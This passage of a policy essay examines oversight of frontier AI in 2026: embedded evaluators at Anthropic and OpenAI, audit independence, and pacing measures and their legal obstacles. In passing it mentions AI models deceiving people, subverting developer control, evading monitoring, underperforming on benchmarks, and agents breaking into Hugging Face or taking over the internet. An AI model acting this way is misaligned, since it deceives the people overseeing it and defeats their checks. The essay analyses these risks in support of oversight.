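METR still agreed that the risk in February had been very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports of such automation after months of public use. The review therefore found the argument weak, though its conclusion was probably true. It also led Anthropic to plan a correction to its public description of the survey. The review took nine weeks from start to publication, about twice the 30 days in the policy. Anthropic neither vetoed it nor redacted anything, but it had the power to veto it, which the policy's terms for external reviewers wouldn't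 allow.

METR had more freedom and much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The table shows readers how much of the conclusion they have to take on trust, though it doesn't let them check the conclusion themselves.

### Procedural audits

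Anthropic also hires a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer could find that a Risk Report was late or never reached the board. It isn't supposed to judge whether Anthropic's conclusions were right, so it could approve a risk assessment based on a badly designed survey as long as the right people had signed it. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

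Such an audit suits promises that leave little to judgement. A slowdown agreement might contain several, such as a start date for a training run or a waiting period before a new model does research. An auditor with access to the computing records could confirm these without knowing much about alignment, so it would be easier to find enough auditors. Checking whether a safeguard is running is harder because the auditor has to test the system, not just read its instructions.

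### Embedded evaluators

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that every frontier company give a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, as the first step of a larger plan to slow development. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step immediately and asked governments to require it of other companies.

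He compared the evaluators to supervisors from banking regulators, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The evaluators have similar access but less power. Banking supervisors can order a bank to change what it does, and the bank can't send them away, whereas Anthropic invited its evaluators and can end the arrangement.

Anthropic announced the first team of embedded evaluators on 15 October. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so it wants evaluators to study this material and share their evidence and conclusions. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six people from METR received company hardware, desks, and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic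 can't veto METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to remove certain sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*.

Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. In November, Amodei included auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for a future law.

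Sam Altman had promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same as Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations, each with its own assignment:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' control and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and plans a separate test of its monitors.
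- Transluce, a research nonprofit, will assess how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs.

The assessors can see source code, training data and unfinished models, but only as each assignment requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that this limited access doesn't fulfil Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's work looks like ordinary contracting because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire and that Goodfire declined.

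The projects are also short. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month visit by six people. A team with a fixed end date can study how OpenAI worked that autumn, but it can't tell a rival the following summer whether OpenAI is still keeping a promise.

Under Apollo's publication terms, OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to stay private, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. What employees say is harder to use, because Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer said that a manager had ignored a warning, and nobody had written this down, OpenAI could refuse to confirm it. Apollo could then report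 only the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions. This would probably make decisions difficult to investigate, since much of the evidence about them is what people remember.

By 4 December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether the models could act against users. Apollo's ability to say so publicly while the work was going on is useful, because a company that expects such publicity has some reason to provide better access.

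Deep access can produce results. Outside testers who had it at OpenAI in 2026 found gaps in the company's monitoring, and OpenAI then extended that monitoring.

With enough access to both companies, METR might eventually be able to tell each whether the other was keeping a joint promise, without passing on any secrets. That could matter more for collective commitments than anything it finds at either company. The present terms don't allow for much of this, because METR's alignment work at OpenAI covers a single training run, and a company could cheat in another. The White House accord doesn't solve this either, because it requires companies to hire external auditors by 31 December but doesn't require those auditors to work inside them.

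### Dependence, expertise and secrecy

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't one, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away, and isn't meaningfully independent. He quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers exclude partners and housemates, but they don't mention friends, former colleagues or people who share an office.

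METR is a nonprofit that asks for donations, but it also receives model access and credits for running models from the companies it assesses. It couldn't do much of its work without that access, so a company can influence METR without paying it.

Gyges is right about authority, and METR's account of its four-company pilot supports him on dependence, but METR can still be a meaningful check on what Anthropic claims. It has publicly told Anthropic that the company's evidence didn't support its conclusion, and that the company's models might have crossed a threshold when Anthropic thought they hadn't. METR can't make Anthropic stop doing something dangerous, so its presence isn't a substitute for someone who can.

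Cotra's answer to evaluators' dependence on companies is to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. This is persuasive, though it works least well on the subjects companies most want to keep secret, as METR's heavily redacted November assessment illustrates.

Few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and many of those who do have worked at AI companies or know people who work there. Strict conflict-of-interest rules therefore shrink an already small group. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help because less specialised auditors could run them. Large consulting firms have plenty of staff but have commercial conflicts of interest.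 Accenture, for example, has a partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude, though Accenture is far too large to depend on the partnership.

Outsiders with access to secrets are also a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point it had accidentally left exposed. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive but called both incidents near-misses. To limit leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and shares the most sensitive material only within small internal groups. Working on a company's own premises and hardware is probably safer because the secrets can stay there.

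### Evidence from banks and auditors

Bank supervision seems to reduce risk. American supervisors pay extra attention to the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, so a bank can get more attention than a similar bank in a district with larger banks. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser compared such banks in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020) and found that those that got more attention held safer loans and had less volatile results, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. This is encouraging for AI companies that fear outside scrutiny will hold them back, though supervisors understand lending far better than anyone understands misalignment.

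But finding a problem does not ensure that it gets fixed, even by bank supervisors, who have legal powers that no AI evaluator has. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known problems quickly enough.

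Financial auditing has a worse incentive problem, because the company under audit pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud. At the time, Andersen was earning about as much from Enron for consulting and other services as for the audit. Congress responded by restricting the other services auditors can sell to companies they audit and by creating a board to oversee auditors.

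An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence of what to change. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above. When auditors were instead assigned at random and paid from a central fund, with someone else rechecking some of their readings, they reported much more truthfully and the factories reduced their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*).

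AI companies could fairly easily copy the central fund by each paying into it, so that no evaluator's income depended on pleasing any one company. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder while so few organisations can do the work. Anthropic's rule that the Trust must approve external reviewers is a modest step towards the same independence, but the company still draws up the list.

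## Agreements to limit the pace of development, competition law and legislation

In 2026 the heads of several frontier AI companies said they wanted a joint limit of some kind. They usually call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development. No frontier company has yet agreed with its rivals on a date before which they would not start a training run, though an auditor could easily check whether a company had started one early.

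### From a staff statement to a plan for legislation

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, his counterparts at Anthropic and Meta, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

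The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, which is probably why so many senior people could sign. Some wanted more, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", and John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

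Amodei went further in his September essay. According to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026), in January he had still considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. He changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly by helping to build its successors, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

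Amodei also said he had rejected calls for a pause in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or act independently in any significant way, so researchers would have learned little by studying them for longer. Current models show many of the failures that researchers need to understand. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spend the time on alignment.

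His plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, coordination among companies and governments in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments, especially China's. On 30 November he added five principles for an American law. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes most of them at length. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block a release, an internal deployment or a training run. The law would also require embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and limit the pace of frontier development more generally.

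| Measure | What one company can do | What the industry can do | What governments can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Invite them | Agree on common terms | Require them |
| Waiting period before a new model helps with research | Adopt one, as Anthropic has | Adopt the same one, at some legal risk | Set and extend it |
| Common safety standards | Propose them | Write them | Make them binding |
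| Limit on the rate of progress | Slow itself down | Agree on a limit, at serious legal risk | Authorise or impose a limit |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Block its own | Nothing binding on outsiders | Create the power by law |
| Coordination with China | Very little | Very little | Negotiate |

To limit the pace of development, Amodei favours a law blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This would make an if-then commitment legally binding. Anthropic withdrew a promise of this kind in February because its rivals weren't bound by one, so his support for a law that binds everyone is at least consistent with that reasoning.

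Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the September essay within hours. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman had already said on a podcast, after the Hugging Face break-in, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In endorsing the essay, Altman also promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI. There is no sign that Musk made a comparable promise with his endorsement, although his company signed the White House accord later that month. Neither man agreed to limit how fast his company develops AI.

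### What a speed limit would measure

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that no one knows what pacing means or how it would work. He expects policymakers to adopt a flawed version in a hurry if nobody prepares a better one. A usable limit needs a quantity that auditors can measure, that tracks the danger, and that a company can't easily manipulate, but each candidate quantity fails at least one of these tests.

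**Training compute** is the easiest to check, because a large training run occupies many chips for a long time. But a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's illustration of its research threshold, a company under the cap could have three times the effective compute after one year and nine times after two. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have been the main source of recent progress, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A company could also move work out of the capped run, for example by using an existing model to prepare better training data.

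**Pretraining loss** captures some of those algorithmic gains. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, meaning a word or part of a word, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity expresses the average loss in another way:

perplexity = e^(average loss)

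A model with an average loss of 0.69 has a perplexity of about 2, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a shared measure and published OpenAI's own figures. Developers would commit not to cross common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He expects more transformative capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average loss, reaches about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's scale.

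There may not be much time to prepare. Cotra and Denain (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026) calculate that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. The company would cross Pachocki's window in about seven weeks at the new rate, compared with about eleven months at the old one.

Average loss per token is hard to compare across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company divides the passage into 160 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses are 0.75 and 0.60. Under a limit of 0.69, only the second company would have to stop. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that the difference in tokenization would make Anthropic's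 models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would largely fix this, if every company used the same test text.

Kaplan welcomed the proposal but found three other problems, which *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes in detail. The most serious is that the loss doesn't measure what a model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's measure of general capability GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

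The second problem is that a company could game the limit by training its model in a way that made the loss worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never used the letter Z would give any text containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch a subtler one they might need to read the training code and data, or train the model further to see whether hidden abilities appeared.

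Kaplan's third concern is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and flaws in some of them contributed to its recent incidents. Limiting the safer stage of training could therefore make development more dangerous, even if the limit also slowed it down.

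**Benchmark indices** measure the finished model, including what it learned through reinforcement learning. The best-known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. A company could game an index by neglecting the skills it measures or by having a model underperform. A rate of progress is also hard to define. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that the growth rate of Anthropic's version of the index rose 1.86-fold if the acceleration began with Claude Opus 4.5, or 4.28-fold if it began with Opus 4.6. A rule against growing more than three times as fast as before would therefore permit or forbid the same progress depending on the starting point.

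How strict a limit is also depends on its baseline. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration of 90% to April 2024, so a limit based on growth before then would be much stricter than one based on growth since. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way temperature does. Nobody knows whether going from 150 to 155 is as big an improvement as going from 155 to 160, so any speed limit in points per year is somewhat arbitrary.

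**Algorithmic progress** can in principle be measured by how much less compute a company needs to reach the same result. But a company could discover a better method and not use it until the limit ended, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. The unused discoveries could leak to less careful developers, or let a company that broke the agreement quickly catch up to where it would have been without the limit. They still support a loss limit, because time gained now may be worth more than the time lost to faster progress later.

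**The share of research done by AI** is closer to the danger that worries Amodei. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking this share, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The share is easy to manipulate if it depends on job descriptions, since a company could have a person approve each experiment a model designed and count the work as human. It is also a poor measure of speed by itself, because models could do 90% of the work in a slow research programme or 50% in a very fast one.

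Kaplan recommends using several measures together: the loss, the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026) likewise thinks, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, that the share of development done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures. A company would find it harder to manipulate several measures than one. But someone would have to decide what to do when the measures gave conflicting results, and companies would have a reason to argue for whichever measure suited them.

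### Waiting periods and compute caps

Two other proposals limit what a company does rather than what its models can do. Amodei's speed limit would make a waiting period like Anthropic's compulsory for significantly more capable models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's 14, and an agency could lengthen it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may also lengthen its own wait over time.

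The effect would probably be modest, because the previous model would be only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait because the company has to wait again after each new generation of models. Four months is still well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

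Lifland reaches broadly similar results for slightly different milestones. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continued. Both estimates rely on versions of the same forecasting model, built by Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, so they don't independently confirm each other. Still, it seems right that delaying one stage of work achieves little if the company can move its effort elsewhere.

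Companies could also exploit the word "significantly". Suppose the wait applied only to improvements of at least five points on some index. A company could make four upgrades of four points each, use every one immediately, and gain 16 points without waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed the wait, instead of with its immediate predecessor.

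*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes into making models more capable. In its example, that share falls from 64% to 19% while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, so the company could still earn money from its chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by a year. They think even that would probably not be enough, and would use the year to arrange something more durable.

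A company could evade the cap by relabelling capability research as safety work or product development. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) therefore proposes counting doubtful cases as capability research, since wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than letting capability work through. Auditors would also need detailed records of what each chip was doing. Dean and Larsen (2026) argue in technical supplements to the proposal that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, a company at the 15% cap could be using 21%, or 40% more than its allowance.

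This looks like the best available measure because it covers every stage of training and depends on records that an auditor can inspect. But algorithms keep improving, so the same 15% would produce more progress each year. The waiting period is simpler to introduce and would work well alongside this measure.

### Why competitors may not be free to slow down together

Even with a perfect measure, an agreement to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. Courts usually judge such agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. But courts treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, whatever the justification, including output restrictions, in which competitors agree to make or sell less.

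A joint pause looks a lot like an anticompetitive agreement. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that competitors would be agreeing on when to develop and release products. He applies competition law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities and notifies other developers, who pause work on similar models until the danger is under control. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit to pausing.

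- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, the risk is low because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is easier to defend, but one company's failed test still reduces another's output.
- If the companies sign a pausing agreement with each other, a court could condemn it automatically.

The law therefore discourages the features that would solve the collective action problem. Felstead notes that commitments, notification, verification and penalties would also prove to a court that an illegal agreement existed. The 2026 pauses at Anthropic and OpenAI were legally safe largely because each company acted alone.

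Safety might not be an adequate defence either. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An AI company could reply that its case differs from an ordinary argument about quality because a catastrophe would harm many people who had never bought its products. That reply is reasonable, but testing it in court could expose the company to damages of three times the harm and to lawsuits by state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

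Safety standards are easier to defend under competition law than limits on speed. If companies agree that no model should go on sale until it can resist certain jailbreaks, they can still compete to meet the standard first, and customers get a better product. Courts often judge agreements on standards under the rule of reason, and Congress required this in 2004 for recognised standards bodies. An agreement not to train a larger model before June leaves companies less to compete over. However, a standard that no company could meet for a year would have much the same effect as a year's pause.

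The EU's treaty explicitly prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment", unless they meet conditions for an exemption. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. The companies held back a technology that would have protected the public, a very different motive from worry about catastrophe. But the case shows that regulators can treat an agreement to limit technical progress as a cartel even without price fixing.

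Governments can help in several ways. According to Felstead, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a joint inquiry into how competitors may collaborate, and several submissions asked them to protect AI safety work. New guidance could explain when officials would weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Informal encouragement from the White House wouldn't be enough either, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval didn't protect oil companies from an antitrust case.

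Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If Congress required developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, companies that obeyed wouldn't be conspiring. A narrower exemption from competition law could let them agree on a pause under government supervision, without allowing them to discuss prices or customers. Amodei also accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Companies may therefore need legislation before they can make some promises, in addition to its use in punishing those that break them.

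### How frameworks became legal duties

Laws already enforce parts of the voluntary frameworks. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments dropped this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

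The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
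|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Write a framework, and report to the EU's AI Office on each model |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Usually within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
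| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Left to the company | Thresholds, safeguards and whether to proceed | Thresholds, safeguards and whether to proceed | What level of risk is acceptable, though the AI Office can challenge it |

The American laws mainly make it harder for a company to keep quiet about its safety work or ignore its published framework, but the company can still change that framework. Under SB 53, a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Anthropic did roughly this voluntarily when it withdrew its pause commitment.

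SB 53 may also miss some important models, because Kaplan's figures suggest that a model can advance the frontier with less training compute than the law's threshold. Legislators could solve this by lowering the threshold or by adding a capability test.

The European Code is the most demanding. Its signatories promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, which puts the central promise of the Seoul commitments into a document that regulators can use. Anthropic therefore still has some obligation to stop, even after its 2026 rewrite. The company first decides for itself what counts as acceptable, but it then has to persuade an outside authority with serious powers. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's fine for one violation.

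None of these laws limits how fast a company can develop AI. A developer could comply with all three while its models did most of its research, as long as it wrote adequate reports and kept the risk within limits that European regulators accepted.

### The federal proposals in December 2026

Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none had become law by early December, when the AI policy publication Transformer compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which fits Amodei's view, reported by Lotz, that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

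The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. This requirement would help with misuse by the public, but not with models used inside a company, as in the Hugging Face break-in or automated research.

The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It is the only one of the three that Transformer describes as letting the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would deal with both competitive pressure and the competition law problem, because every company would have to slow down and none would need an agreement with its rivals.

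Timing is a serious weakness of the legislation, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, a year after the end of the period in which Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet. The bills would also lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats would then control both houses, but the bills would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he has promised not to stifle AI.

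Amodei's preferred law would leave existing liability in place, so a company couldn't avoid paying for harm by showing that it had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on this and on letting states go further. He adds that liability isn't enough by itself because "the incentives do not line up". This argument is strongest for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

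### China and open-weight developers

Many people object that if American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would overtake them. The leading American companies are only months ahead, so a slowdown of a year or two could erase their lead. The best open-weight models also come from China, and anyone can use them without accepting American safety rules.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that this lead isn't America's main advantage. The United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and China would need years to catch up. Parrack thinks American companies could cap their research without the country losing its advantage, as long as they kept using AI throughout the economy.

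Rough arithmetic supports him. If China has one unit of computing power and America has nine, a 15% cap would leave American companies with 1.35 units for capability research. Chinese companies that devoted 64% of their computing power to it, as the uncapped company does in Larsen and Dean's example, would have 0.64 units. America would still use about twice as much. But this calculation treats each country as one developer and assumes that Chinese companies don't steal American discoveries or find much better algorithms of their own.

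Amodei proposes slowing China by other means, mainly tighter controls on chips. According to Mowshowitz, he supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security measures in Congress. These would help to preserve the advantage that Parrack describes, but could also make China less likely to cooperate on safety. Amodei wants both the advantage and the cooperation, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

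Lifland instead concludes from the short American lead that the United States will need an international agreement. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, which America can't gain by itself. The employees' statement also asked for an international effort. The Chinese threat seems manageable during a pause of a few months, but for a pause of several years, the United States would probably need China to agree and a way to check what both countries were doing.

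### Entrenchment and who decides

A joint slowdown could also protect the companies already in front. Their customers would have less reason to switch if no rival could release a much better model, and large companies can more easily afford auditors and lawyers. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which doesn't entirely remove this suspicion. Felstead supports a narrow mechanism for safety but warns that it could become a cover for ordinary collusion in an already highly concentrated industry.

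The effect on competition depends on the kind of limit. A slowdown that required every company to keep the same distance from its rivals would preserve the existing order. A ceiling on capability would let smaller companies catch up, because the leaders would have to stop there. A cap on the share of its computing power that each company could use for development would fall between the two, since it would slow everyone but leave the company with the most chips ahead. Legislators could reduce the advantage to large companies by exempting developers that are well behind the frontier, as California partly does.

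It is also hard to justify letting a few executives decide how fast a technology should change everyone else's lives. They own shares in the companies, and the public can't vote them out. The employees asked for government support, and Amodei's principles would give public officials the final say over dangerous models, under a defined procedure that prevents secret or arbitrary decisions. Lifland expects disputed judgements even so, because no one can assess the risks well. He thinks the government should have this power regardless, because companies can't be trusted to weigh the public's interests against their own.

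### Pacing or a pause

Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, values the technology's benefits, and believes companies can build it safely. Leicht thinks halting progress and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder, whereas pacing lets governments speed up or slow down as conditions change.

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that America was serious, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This plan is more flexible than a permanent ban, and the initial pause could be short. But it requires the American government to stop its own companies before it knows whether China will reciprocate, which the current administration has shown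 no willingness to do.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. If Amodei is right that a year or two of extra work could greatly reduce the risk, a strict cap on research might gain about half the time needed, and a waiting period would add a few months. If Lifland is right that the work will take many years, those measures are useful mostly as preparation for a much longer slowdown.
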